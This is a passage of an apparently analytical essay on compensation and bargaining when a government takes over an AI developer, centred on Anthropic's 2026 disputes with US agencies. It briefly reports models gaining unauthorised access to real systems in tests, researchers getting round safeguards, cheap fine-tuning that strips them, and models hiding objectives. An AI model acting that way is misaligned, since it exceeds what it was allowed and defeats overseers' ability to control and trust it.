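The investor needs a payment of at least 35 per cent of the project's value to break even. Any payment above that level gets both the useful project and the wasteful one built, so no single percentage gets only the useful one built.

One solution is to pay what the property is worth to the state. The investor would then receive nothing for the first project and 115 for the second, and would make the right decision both times. Benjamin Hermalin proposed a rule of this kind in *An Economic Analysis of Takings* (1995). American law comes surprisingly close to this, because it treats deleting a model very differently from using one. But it bases payment on the owner's loss, so a developer could collect the full market price for a model that turned out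 to be only slightly useful to the army.

The chartered companies offer some evidence that owners invest less when they expect to lose their property. William III feared that the East India Company would neglect its property if he gave it notice, and Hicks Beach attributed the Royal Niger Company's heavy spending to its belief that it would stay. But both men were explaining decisions they wanted to defend, and neither had measured how expectations affected investment.

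Expected compensation also matters less to some projects than to others. Suppose a project costs 100, has a 20 per cent risk of takeover, and would be worthless to its investors if taken over without compensation. Compensation affects whether they build it only if its private value without a takeover is between 100 and 125. Below 100 the project isn't worth building, and above 125 it is worth building even without compensation. At a 50 per cent risk, the upper limit rises to 200. Investors who hope to multiply their money several times over will therefore fund a new AI developer whatever they think of takings law. But compensation can still affect how much the developer builds, because its last data centre may be close to breaking even when the company as a whole is expected to be very profitable.

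### Whether having to pay restrains a government

A promise of payment also affects the government. Suppose a company is worth 115 to its owners and would be worth 60 to the state. Officials would not take it if they had to pay 115, but they might if they could have it for nothing, which would destroy 55 of value. Economists call this fiscal illusion, meaning that officials count only the costs in their own budget. Blume, Rubinfeld and Shapiro accepted that fiscal illusion weakens their case against compensation.

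Kaplow replied that such officials may also overlook the benefits of the government's actions, since it does not collect most of them in cash. Making officials pay full compensation could then prevent worthwhile takeovers. This is a serious worry with AI, because a government facing a $1.5 trillion bill might leave a dangerous developer alone for too long.

Daryl Levinson replied differently in *Making Government Pay* (2000), arguing that politicians care more about votes than budgets and that paying the owners may make a takeover easier by quieting the people most determined to resist it. The East India Company fits his argument fairly well, since its guaranteed dividend gave the proprietors little reason to fight the takeover in 1858 and cost British voters nothing. Compensation restrains a government only if the government, or somebody it answers to, pays it. Congress would probably feel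 the cost of buying an AI developer, since it would have to borrow the money in public.

Frank Michelman had already suggested a way to weigh these concerns in *Property, Utility, and Fairness* (1967). He compared the cost of arranging compensation with what he called demoralization costs. These include the distress of people who lose property without payment, and the work and investment that others give up because they fear the same treatment. Under his test, a government should compensate owners if demoralization costs would exceed the cost of arranging compensation. If the lower of the two costs would exceed the gains from the takeover, the government should leave the property alone.

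If the government seized an AI developer without payment, the effect on investors in other companies might matter more than the effect on the developer's own investors. Those investing in chips, rockets and biotechnology might demand higher returns. They would probably worry less if the developer had just caused a disaster than if it had only quarrelled with the president.

### Building a dangerous model and handing it over

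Expected payment could make a developer more willing to build a model that the state will have to seize, and also more willing to hand it over. Before training starts, a promise of payment makes a dangerous project look like a safer investment to its owners. Once the developer learns that its model is dangerous, the same promise gives it less to lose by telling the government.

Suppose a developer can spend 100 on either of two models. An ordinary model will earn 115 for certain. A riskier one will earn 130 if all goes well, but has a 30 per cent chance of proving too dangerous for a private company to keep. The developer will learn of the danger before officials do. If it hides the problem, officials have an even chance of finding out and taking the model without payment, so hiding is worth 65 on average.

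| Payment for handing over a dangerous model | What the developer does if the model is dangerous | Average return from the riskier model |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Hides it | 110.5 |
| Just over 65 | Hands it over | About 110.5 |
| 130 | Hands it over | 130 |

With full payment, the developer chooses the riskier model because it returns 130 rather than 115. A payment of just over 65 is enough to get the developer to hand over the model, and it barely makes the riskier model more attractive, since the developer could already expect 65 by keeping quiet. Better inspection reduces the necessary payment. If officials had an 80 per cent chance of discovering the problem, hiding it would be worth only 26, and the riskier model would return 98.8 on average, less than it cost.

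The example suggests that a government worried about safety should pay part of the full value for a voluntary handover and also spend money on inspectors. The government would struggle to set the right amount because nobody knows the real odds of detection. An American developer that hadn't agreed to a lower price beforehand could also ask a court for the full market price of a model the government meant to use.

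Compensation would depend heavily on the valuation date, because buyers would pay little for a model they knew the government was about to forbid. If the valuer used a price from before anyone knew about the danger, the public would in effect insure the shareholders against it. Using a later price would leave the loss with the shareholders, but would also give the developer a reason to hide the danger until the sale. A fixed reward for early disclosure could offset that incentive.

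Even without compensation, shareholders can lose no more than their shares are worth in a disaster. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident, according to Nolan (2026), *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. Other people would bear whatever loss shareholders and insurers did not cover. A promise to buy the company at full price would make this moral hazard worse.

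This is all argument, and the little evidence from AI companies does not test it. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, reports that Anthropic disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. But companies selling shares to the public have to disclose important risks, so this does not show how a developer would behave if disclosure might mean losing the company.

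### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic published its prospectus on 26 October 2026, and about 94 of its roughly 300 pages described risks. Commentators disagreed about how well it covered a government takeover. Nolan listed "possible nationalization" among the political risks in the filing. Two weeks later, *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?* (Porcaro, 2026) suggested that the filing might have missed the risk of the government seizing control at well below the market price. Both could be right, since a company can mention nationalisation without explaining how little its shareholders might receive.

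Anthropic was more specific about lesser kinds of government pressure. It told investors that its politics and views on safety could expose it to "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety*). It warned of possible investigations, selective enforcement, or worse treatment over contracts and staff visas. It also listed a Federal Trade Commission inquiry and the possible return of export controls on its models, but said it expected to keep speaking out on AI policy.

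Warning investors about changes in government policy is partly routine. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Warns Government Attitudes May Hurt Customer Ties, IPO Prospectus Shows* (2026) notes that companies often do so, especially if they sell to the government. Lawyers have good reason to include risks that may never materialise, because shareholders can sue over one that the company left out. A warning is therefore weak evidence of how likely the company thinks a takeover is.

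But Anthropic was already in a serious dispute with the government. In February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models because the company would not allow every lawful military use, and the Department of War labelled the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic won in court in August, but that did not settle the dispute. In September a divided appeals panel in Washington upheld the label, Nolan reports, and Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case. If the label survives, shareholders will have a much weaker claim to be compensated for the lost business in any later valuation.

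OpenAI also filed confidentially to go public, which let it put off showing outsiders its own list of risks.

### What investors did

Even without a prospectus, investors could know that the government might intervene. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes how Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened on 24 February to use the Act to make Anthropic supply its technology on the Pentagon's terms. After the government imposed an export control on the company in June, the cloud-computing analyst David Linthicum told Fortune (2026) that anyone betting on AI companies should have seen government intervention coming. Kaplow would presumably agree and add that such investors need no compensation.

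They kept buying anyway. The table's valuations come from Fortune (2026) for December and June, Scientific American for February, and Anthropic's offer price for November.

| Date | Anthropic's valuation | What had recently happened |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | $183 billion | – |
| Mid-February 2026 | $380 billion | The Pentagon had signalled that it might label the company a supply-chain risk |
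| 1 June 2026 | $965 billion | Hegseth had threatened to use the Defense Production Act, and Trump had told agencies to stop using the models |
| 19 November 2026 | $1.5 trillion | The government had imposed an export control, and politicians had proposed public stakes in AI companies |

By the time of the prospectus, investors had put $141 billion into Anthropic, according to Mowshowitz. The threats did not stop them from funding it. They may have reduced the price investors were willing to pay, but Anthropic's business was growing so fast that a reduction would be hard to see. Hegseth had also threatened to make the company supply its technology, which is very different from buying out its shareholders.

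The developer did not obviously slow down either. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus to mean that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it develops AI that can improve itself. A company that believes this has a strong reason to keep building regardless of what it expects from the government, so we can learn little about the effect of compensation from its behaviour. The investors who bought the Hudson's Bay Company in 1863 are a better example of people buying an asset in the hope of compensation, though they mostly bought an old claim to land and built very little.

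### Why a high share price does not show that investors expect full payment

Ignoring the time value of money, investors who do not mind risk should price a share at

(1 − *q*) × *V* + *q* × *R*,

where *q* is the chance of a takeover, *V* is what the share is worth if the company stays private, and *R* is what the government would pay for it. Anyone can look up the price, but the other three numbers are guesses. The table shows what investors must have thought an Anthropic share was worth without a takeover, given the price of about $121 on 3 December.

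| Chance of a takeover | If they expected no payment | If they expected $60.50 | If they expected $121 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $127 | $124 | $121 |
| 20% | $151 | $136 | $121 |
| 50% | $242 | $182 | $121 |

An optimist who expects the government to pay nothing can offer the same price as a more cautious investor who expects full payment. The price may also be high because buyers think a takeover is very unlikely. Investors who worry about a takeover may have stayed away, leaving the shares to people who don't.

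Porcaro gives a reason to expect less than full payment. If a company has 100 million shares at $2 each, a government could take all of them for $200 million, or take 51 per cent for $102 million and still control the company. Taking control of Anthropic might cost proportionally less. A trust holds a special share that lets it appoint a majority of the directors, and a company belonging to the founders holds another with 50.1 per cent of the votes. Neither share carries a claim on profits. A government that took only those two shares would control Anthropic, and Porcaro thinks it might owe far less than the $1.4 trillion valuation the company was then seeking.

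The ordinary shareholders would keep their shares, so they might struggle to show that the government had taken anything from them. Anthropic had also warned them that it might not maximise profits and that the trust might act against their financial interests. But in agreeing to let the founders run the company, they did not consent to Pentagon control. *Pewee Coal* also suggests that a government can take a business while leaving its owners and managers in place. Porcaro himself expects lawsuits and a sceptical court. A judge would probably consider more than the two shares, especially if the government ran the company for its own purposes.

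Even a small chance of success should lower what investors expect to receive. It would also divide their interests from those of the founders, who largely decide what Anthropic builds and would have a claim for their lost control. The founders could face some moral hazard even if investors expected to lose heavily in a takeover.

Share prices would be more informative about expected compensation on days when takeover news arrived. A higher chance of takeover should lower the price if investors expected less than full payment, and leave it roughly unchanged if they expected full payment. Suppose the chance of a takeover in a betting market rose from 5 to 15 per cent in a day, and the shares fell 4 per cent relative to other technology companies. The 10-point rise in risk would have cost investors 4 per cent, so they must have expected a takeover to cost them about 40 per cent of the shares'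 value and the government to pay the other 60 per cent.

Analysts have had little chance to see how Anthropic's investors react to the prospect of a state takeover, because the company listed its shares only after the ownership proposals of June. Prediction markets gave a rough guide to its value before the listing, and Mowshowitz reports that traders on them marked the company down by about 4 per cent in response to its third-quarter revenue. The shares have since moved so much that a small reaction to takeover news would be hard to detect. PitchBook (2026) scored Anthropic's governance at 8.0 before the prospectus appeared and thought the filing could move the score to between 5.5 and 8.5, but its doubts were about the founders and the trust, not the risk of a state takeover.

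## Bargaining over the terms of a takeover

The parties to a takeover of an AI developer would probably negotiate before any court decided what the government owed. The terms would depend on each side's outside option, which is what it would get if the talks failed. The best recent evidence comes from the 2026 disputes between Anthropic and the US government. Those disputes were about who could use Anthropic's models and for what, not who owned the company, but a government that wanted to buy it would use much the same means.

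### A formula for the price

Economists usually start from a result that John Nash published in 1950. Two sides should make a deal only if it gives them more in total than they would get separately. The difference is the surplus. The price is the holder's outside option plus the holder's share of the surplus:

*P* = *H* + *a* × (*V* − *H* − *S*).

Here *V* is what the company is worth to the state, *H* is the holder's outside option, *S* is the state's outside option, and *a* is the holder's share of the surplus.

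Suppose a developer is worth 1,000 to the state. If the talks fail, the holder keeps a business worth 400 and the state gets 200 from using other companies' models. A deal therefore creates a surplus of 400. If the two sides split it equally, the price is 600 and the state nets 400.

Now suppose the state first applies pressure by cancelling contracts and restricting sales, which cuts the holder's outside option to 200. But some of the researchers resign, which lowers the company's value to the state by 300, to 700. The price falls by only 250, to 350, so the state nets 350, which is 50 less than it would have without the pressure.

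| | No pressure | Pressure, with resignations | No pressure, better alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value to the state | 1,000 | 700 | 1,000 |
| Holder's outside option | 400 | 200 | 400 |
| State's outside option | 200 | 200 | 400 |
| Surplus | 400 | 300 | 200 |
| Price | 600 | 350 | 500 |
| State nets | 400 | 350 | 500 |

Pressure helps the state only if it reduces the holder's outside option by more than it reduces the company's value, however the two sides split the surplus. In the last column, where the state has found better suppliers instead of hurting the developer, it nets 500 and nobody resigns.

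The equal split is only an assumption. Ariel Rubinstein showed in 1982 that when two sides take turns making offers, the more patient one gets the larger share. If the state discounts the future at 30 per cent a year and the holder at 10 per cent, the holder gets three-quarters of the surplus and the price rises to 700. An emergency would make a government impatient, as huge computing bills would a developer.

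Economists also disagree about whether outside options work in this way. Some argue that a threat to walk out matters only if walking out would bring more than the deal on offer. On that view the two sides would split the 1,000 equally, because neither could get 500 elsewhere, and the state would gain nothing by cutting the holder's option from 400 to 200. Ken Binmore, Avner Shaked and John Sutton tested the two theories in a laboratory in 1989, and their subjects mostly bargained as this second theory predicts. The first formula fits better when a side keeps earning money during the talks, as a developer with paying customers does. A government that wants to weaken a developer's bargaining position should therefore target its current sales.

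An American owner can also sue for market value if the government takes the company, so what the owner can expect without a deal should not fall far below the likely award, minus the cost and delay of suing. But a developer usually has no such claim if it loses a contract or an export market, and that kind of pressure can come long before anyone mentions a purchase.

### What each side can use

| Government's means | What it can do | Drawback for the government |
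|---|---|---|
| Contracts | Offer or withdraw business and loan guarantees | A rich developer may not need them |
| Export controls | Cut off foreign customers and foreign staff | Americans may lose the product too |
| Procurement bans | Keep the developer out of official systems | Officials lose the product |
| Permits | Delay data centres, power supplies and visas | It slows an industry the government wants to grow |
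| New law | Authorise a takeover or change the rules | Congress must agree, and owners may be due payment |

| Developer's means | What it can do | Drawback for the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Staff who can leave | Reduce what the government would be buying | They may also leave if the developer gives in |
| Unwritten know-how | Keep part of the company's value out of reach | It goes out of date |
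| Customers | Provide income and complain to politicians | They may switch to a safer supplier |
| Courts | Block unlawful orders | Cases take months or years |
| Public opinion | Make pressure politically costly | It can turn against the developer |
| Rivals | Give officials a reason not to let the company fall behind foreign competitors | Domestic rivals can take its contracts |

*Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, by a former technical employee of a frontier lab who writes as jhallard, adds some less obvious government measures. Officials could press chip suppliers to serve a more cooperative developer first. They could require security clearances for some kinds of AI work and then exempt favoured companies, which would push researchers towards those companies. They could also write regulations that burden an uncooperative developer, though according to the essay these would slow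 it down without easily making the favoured companies more capable.

### Sunk money and lost leverage

In *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971), a book about multinational companies, the economist Raymond Vernon described a related problem he called the obsolescing bargain. A country that wants a copper mine offers a foreign investor good terms, because the investor can still take its money elsewhere. After digging the mine, the investor cannot move it, so the government can demand higher taxes or take the mine over.

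Suppose a mine costs 100 to build and will produce 180, and the state gets nothing without a deal. Before construction, the investor's outside option is to keep its 100, so the surplus is 80 and an equal split gives the investor 140, its 100 plus half the surplus. After construction, the investor has spent the 100 and the mine is worth nothing to anyone else, so its outside option is zero. A new bargain that splits the 180 equally gives the investor 90, which is less than it spent, so an investor who expects this renegotiation will not build the mine.

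A data centre is an AI developer's closest equivalent to a mine because the building and its power supply cannot be moved, though the owner could sell the chips. Long contracts for computing power commit a developer in a similar way, even when someone else owns the building. Anthropic cannot cancel its contracts, so it would have to keep paying if the government stopped it from selling its models.

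Weights fit the theory less well because a frontier model loses much of its value within months. The developer has already spent the money to train it, and a government with a copy needs no further help to run it, but the government soon has to bargain over the next model, which the developer has not yet built. The developer's leverage therefore lasts longer than the copy's value. When Stephen Kobrin tested Vernon's idea on manufacturers in 1987, he similarly found that their bargains did not decay as mining companies' did, partly because the manufacturers kept bringing in new technology.

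California does not enforce agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor, so an AI developer's researchers there can leave whenever they like. Foreign researchers have less freedom if their visas depend on their employer. The developer's investors have sunk a great deal of money into assets that are hard to move, but they also rely on employees who can easily leave.

### The threats of February

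At the start of 2026 the Pentagon depended heavily on Anthropic, which was the first frontier developer to put its models on the government's classified networks. Anthropic's contracts did not allow the military to use its Claude models for mass domestic surveillance or for fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human decision. The Pentagon wanted permission to use the models for any lawful purpose.

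Anthropic's chief executive wrote on 26 February that officials had threatened to remove the company from their systems, label it a supply-chain risk, and use the Defense Production Act to force it to drop the two restrictions (Amodei, 2026, *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*). He refused, and called the last two threats contradictory, since one treated Anthropic as a danger and the other treated Claude as essential.

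He had a point about bargaining, because a buyer that says it must have a product admits that its alternatives are poor, which undermines a threat to stop buying. But the two threats can be consistent, since an army that depends on a supplier it does not trust has good reason either to force the supplier to cooperate or to get rid of it.

On 27 February President Trump announced that federal agencies would stop using Anthropic's products, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced the company's designation as a supply-chain risk, and the Pentagon announced a deal with OpenAI. The OpenAI deal was the quickest way for the government to improve its alternative to an agreement with Anthropic, and it showed Anthropic that a rival would take the business.

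Amodei (2026) argued in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that a formal letter that arrived on 4 March covered only work done directly under the department's contracts, so a defence contractor could still use Claude for everything else. He also offered to supply the models at nominal cost, with engineers to support them, for as long as the military needed to switch away from them.

The offer gave away most of the leverage Anthropic had then, since American forces were using its software while fighting a war. But threatening to cut them off would have proved the Pentagon's argument that it could not rely on the company. It would also have looked terrible in court and in the newspapers.

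### The export controls of June

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted partners working on cyber defence. At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, the company received a US government order barring all foreign nationals from both. It could not immediately check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone (*Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026).

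The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Many of them needed the models for their work, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). A developer that uses its best model to build the next one loses time when its staff cannot use that model, so the order reduced current sales and slowed future development.

The trigger was a report by researchers at Amazon, who had got round Fable's safeguards and made it find software flaws. Amazon was one of Anthropic's largest investors and its main cloud supplier, but also sold competing models. Roytburg (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem*, quotes analysts who thought Amazon might not mind a setback for the leader, but the researchers may simply have been alarmed.

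Anthropic replied that less capable models could find the same flaws. Dozens of security executives signed a letter calling the ability a normal feature of any model that writes secure code, and one of them warned that the ban would hurt defenders as well as attackers. Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington that weekend. David Linthicum, a cloud analyst, predicted that the two sides would make up within 48 hours and quarrel again six weeks later.

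It took eighteen days. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable came back the next day. Mythos returned only to a set of approved American organisations. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) lists what the company did and promised in the meantime:

- It trained a new safety filter that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 per cent of the time. The filter also blocks more harmless coding requests.
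- It would give officials earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, with its own staff to help test them.
- It would tell the government quickly about serious ways round its safeguards and about patterns of misuse.
- It would provide staff and computing power for joint research.
- It would work with the government and other companies on a voluntary security standard for the industry.

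In a letter described by DW, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said his department could reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or the company failed to keep its commitments.

Anthropic gave more ground in eighteen days in June than in the entire earlier dispute, partly because more money was at stake. The Pentagon was one customer, while the export order took Anthropic's newest product away from all its customers. By Mowshowitz's figures, Anthropic's second-quarter revenue averaged about $127 million a day, so losing all of it for eighteen days would have cost about $2.3 billion. The actual loss was much smaller because Anthropic's older models stayed on sale, but nobody knew at first how long the ban would last.

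The other reason is that the government asked for less. Anthropic had already been testing models with officials for nearly two years and had said publicly that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, under a fair process set out in law. The published commitments do not mention surveillance or autonomous weapons. A company will agree quickly to do more of what it already does, so the June settlement does not show that export controls could have made Anthropic give up its restrictions on those two uses.

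The administration also put pressure on OpenAI, Anthropic's main competitor. On 26 June OpenAI said it would limit its new GPT-5.6 Sol to government-approved customers at the administration's request, according to ABC News' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026). Anthropic had just lost its best model overnight, which presumably made OpenAI more willing to agree.

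### What the courts changed

Anthropic challenged the Pentagon's two supply-chain designations in separate courts because they rested on different statutes. According to Anthropic's appeal brief (2026), one rested on a defence procurement law. The other, which the company received on 19 March, rested on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, and only the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, could review it.

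Anthropic won in California. A judge suspended the first designation on 26 March, a month after the original threat. In late August, the court found that the company's products posed no meaningful threat to national security and that the designation was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*).

The ruling also barred the government from enforcing measures meant to cut Anthropic off from federal work, according to CBS News' *Judge rules Trump administration illegally punished AI firm Anthropic*.

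Anthropic has so far lost in Washington. In April the appeals court refused to pause the second designation. According to MeriTalk, the judges compared "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" with judicial interference in wartime buying. On 25 September two of the three judges upheld the designation in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (D.C. Circuit, 2026).

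The 2018 Act lets an agency exclude a supplier to reduce the risk that somebody will sabotage or manipulate the agency's information systems. The majority noted that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, and that these had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. There was also a dispute over whether the contract allowed the military to use Claude in an ongoing operation. The majority thought this gave the Pentagon ample reason to doubt that Claude would work when needed. They rejected the free-speech claim because they thought the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions on AI regulation.

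Any customer may stop buying from a supplier that refuses its terms, but the D.C. Circuit's Anthropic ruling also allows the government to keep that supplier out of its contractors' defence work. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from the technology trade association CCIA, objects that the ruling widens what counts as a supply-chain risk and leaves contractors with more uncertainty. If the ruling stands, every developer that sells to the Pentagon will have less bargaining power when it wants to restrict how the military uses its models.

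On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably do so because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018.

The Pentagon began replacing Anthropic's models without waiting for the courts, and by mid-June it said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work to other models. Constantin (2026), in *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher*, reported that 90 per cent of its classified AI work had left Anthropic by 10 September. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reported that officials expected to finish within weeks. The August ruling cleared Anthropic's name in one court, but it came too late for the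 company to keep much of the Pentagon's business.

Other parts of the government had meanwhile made peace with Anthropic. "They've done what we asked," Lutnick said in an interview at the start of September (Curi, 2026, *Lutnick*). Tom Brown, one of the company's founders, had repaired relations in several conversations with Lutnick and the national cyber director. Brown also praised the president's support for data centres before an audience of foreign ministers. A developer can exploit such divisions by settling with one department while it fights another. A government that wanted to buy the company would need to put one person in charge of the talks.

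| | Government | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Restrictions on surveillance and weapons | Failed to get them removed | Kept them |
| Military work | Reduced its dependence on one supplier, but had to replace Claude | Lost most or all of it |
| Export controls | Won earlier access to new models and kept the power to reimpose controls | Lost its newest models for eighteen days, then got Fable back with stricter filters |
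| Courts | Lost in California, won the first round in Washington | The reverse |

Neither side clearly won. Anthropic kept the two restrictions but lost a customer it could do without, and its valuation rose throughout. The Pentagon gave up a product it valued but made itself harder to bargain with next time. Anthropic may still lose other customers over the dispute. Nolan reports that the company warned in its prospectus of "significant reputational harm" however the litigation ends, because buyers might delay purchases or ask for extra protection in their contracts.

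### Whether pressure would ruin the company

In the essay, jhallard argues that a government could win every stage of a dispute like this and still gain very little. The essay imagines the dispute going further than it did. The government first obtains an existing model, which is soon out of date. It then obtains the latest one, but that model refuses some military tasks because its developer trained it to. So the government forces the developer to retrain it.

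At this point the staff begin to stay late less often and write more memos to protect themselves. Three or four senior researchers leave within a month, probably starting with those who work on safety, and their managers spend weeks reorganising the teams. Investors notice and become reluctant to pay for computing power the company has already ordered. The government has to guarantee the company's debts and asks for board seats in return. Security clearances then divide the staff, progress slows, and customers move to better models, so the company is no longer at the frontier by the time the government controls it.

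Much of this depends on how hard the staff are to replace. According to the essay, building a frontier model takes skill, luck and judgement that nobody can fully write down. It gives the example of Meta, which hired leading researchers from its rivals for tens of millions of dollars each and still had not caught up by early 2026. Many of the most important researchers are also rich enough to resign on principle. Anthropic's listing in November will make resigning easier for its employees once they can sell their shares.

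William III had a similar worry about giving the East India Company notice. But the events of 2026 only partly support the argument, because investors kept backing Anthropic through a procurement ban, an export ban and two court cases. The financial spiral the essay describes would require either much heavier pressure or a slower-growing company.

We can learn less about staff from the disputes, because the government never forced Anthropic to retrain Claude. It excluded the company instead, which gave researchers no reason to quit. There is some evidence that they would have cared about forced retraining, since employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the Washington case. If researchers at rival companies hold the same views, a government that drove Anthropic's staff away might have trouble with its next supplier too. But OpenAI signed its deal with the Pentagon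 anyway, so its employees' opinions did not decide the matter.

### If the staff matter less

The essay also gives the main objection to its own argument, which is that AI developers are trying to automate their research. A company that depends on 200 irreplaceable researchers is fragile, but one run by 15 executives, with AI doing most of the work, would be more like an ordinary defence contractor, and the government knows how to pressure executives.

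To see how much this could matter, suppose that pressure cuts the holder's outside option from 400 to 200, as in the first example, but that resignations now do less damage.

| Value lost through resignations | Price | State nets |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 350 | 350 |
| 200 | 400 | 400 |
| 100 | 450 | 450 |
| None | 500 | 500 |

Without pressure, the state netted 400. It therefore nets more by applying pressure once losses from resignations fall below 200, a fifth of the company's value. This means coercion can become tempting to a government before full automation.

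It is hard to say how close the developers are. In August 2025 Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers. They reported using Claude in about 60 per cent of their work, but more than half said they could fully delegate no more than a fifth of it. Models have improved a great deal since then. Anthropic's prospectus, as Nolan quotes it, says they write "a large and growing share of our code" and increasingly do research, including safety research. The passage gives no percentage, and share of code would be a poor measure of leverage anyway. If AI writes nine-tenths of the code but a few dozen people still choose the experiments and notice when a result is wrong, those people may be harder to replace than before.

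The reply is stronger because weights can be copied. Researchers who resigned would take their knowledge with them, but the government could still run thousands of copies of a model that can do research. The refusals that worried the Pentagon might not be much of an obstacle either. In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues broke the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by training it further on ten examples, for less than 20 cents. A newer model's safeguards would probably be harder to break, but a government holding the weights could try many times.

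The government would still need computing power and people who could judge the model's research. Anthropic's prospectus warns that its models have become better at hiding their objectives, and that misaligned models could undermine the research they carry out. A government that had lost the safety team would struggle to detect this. Automation could also help employees who leave, since a small group with access to a good model and enough money could start a competitor with far fewer staff than Anthropic needed.

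The essay concludes that the government's easiest course may be to wait until the researchers matter less. Waiting could be expensive, since a government that had to pay market value would have owed about $1.1 trillion more for Anthropic in November than in February. If developers' staff are their best protection, developers should prefer to agree terms while the government still needs those people, and to put the terms in a contract or statute that will hold afterwards.
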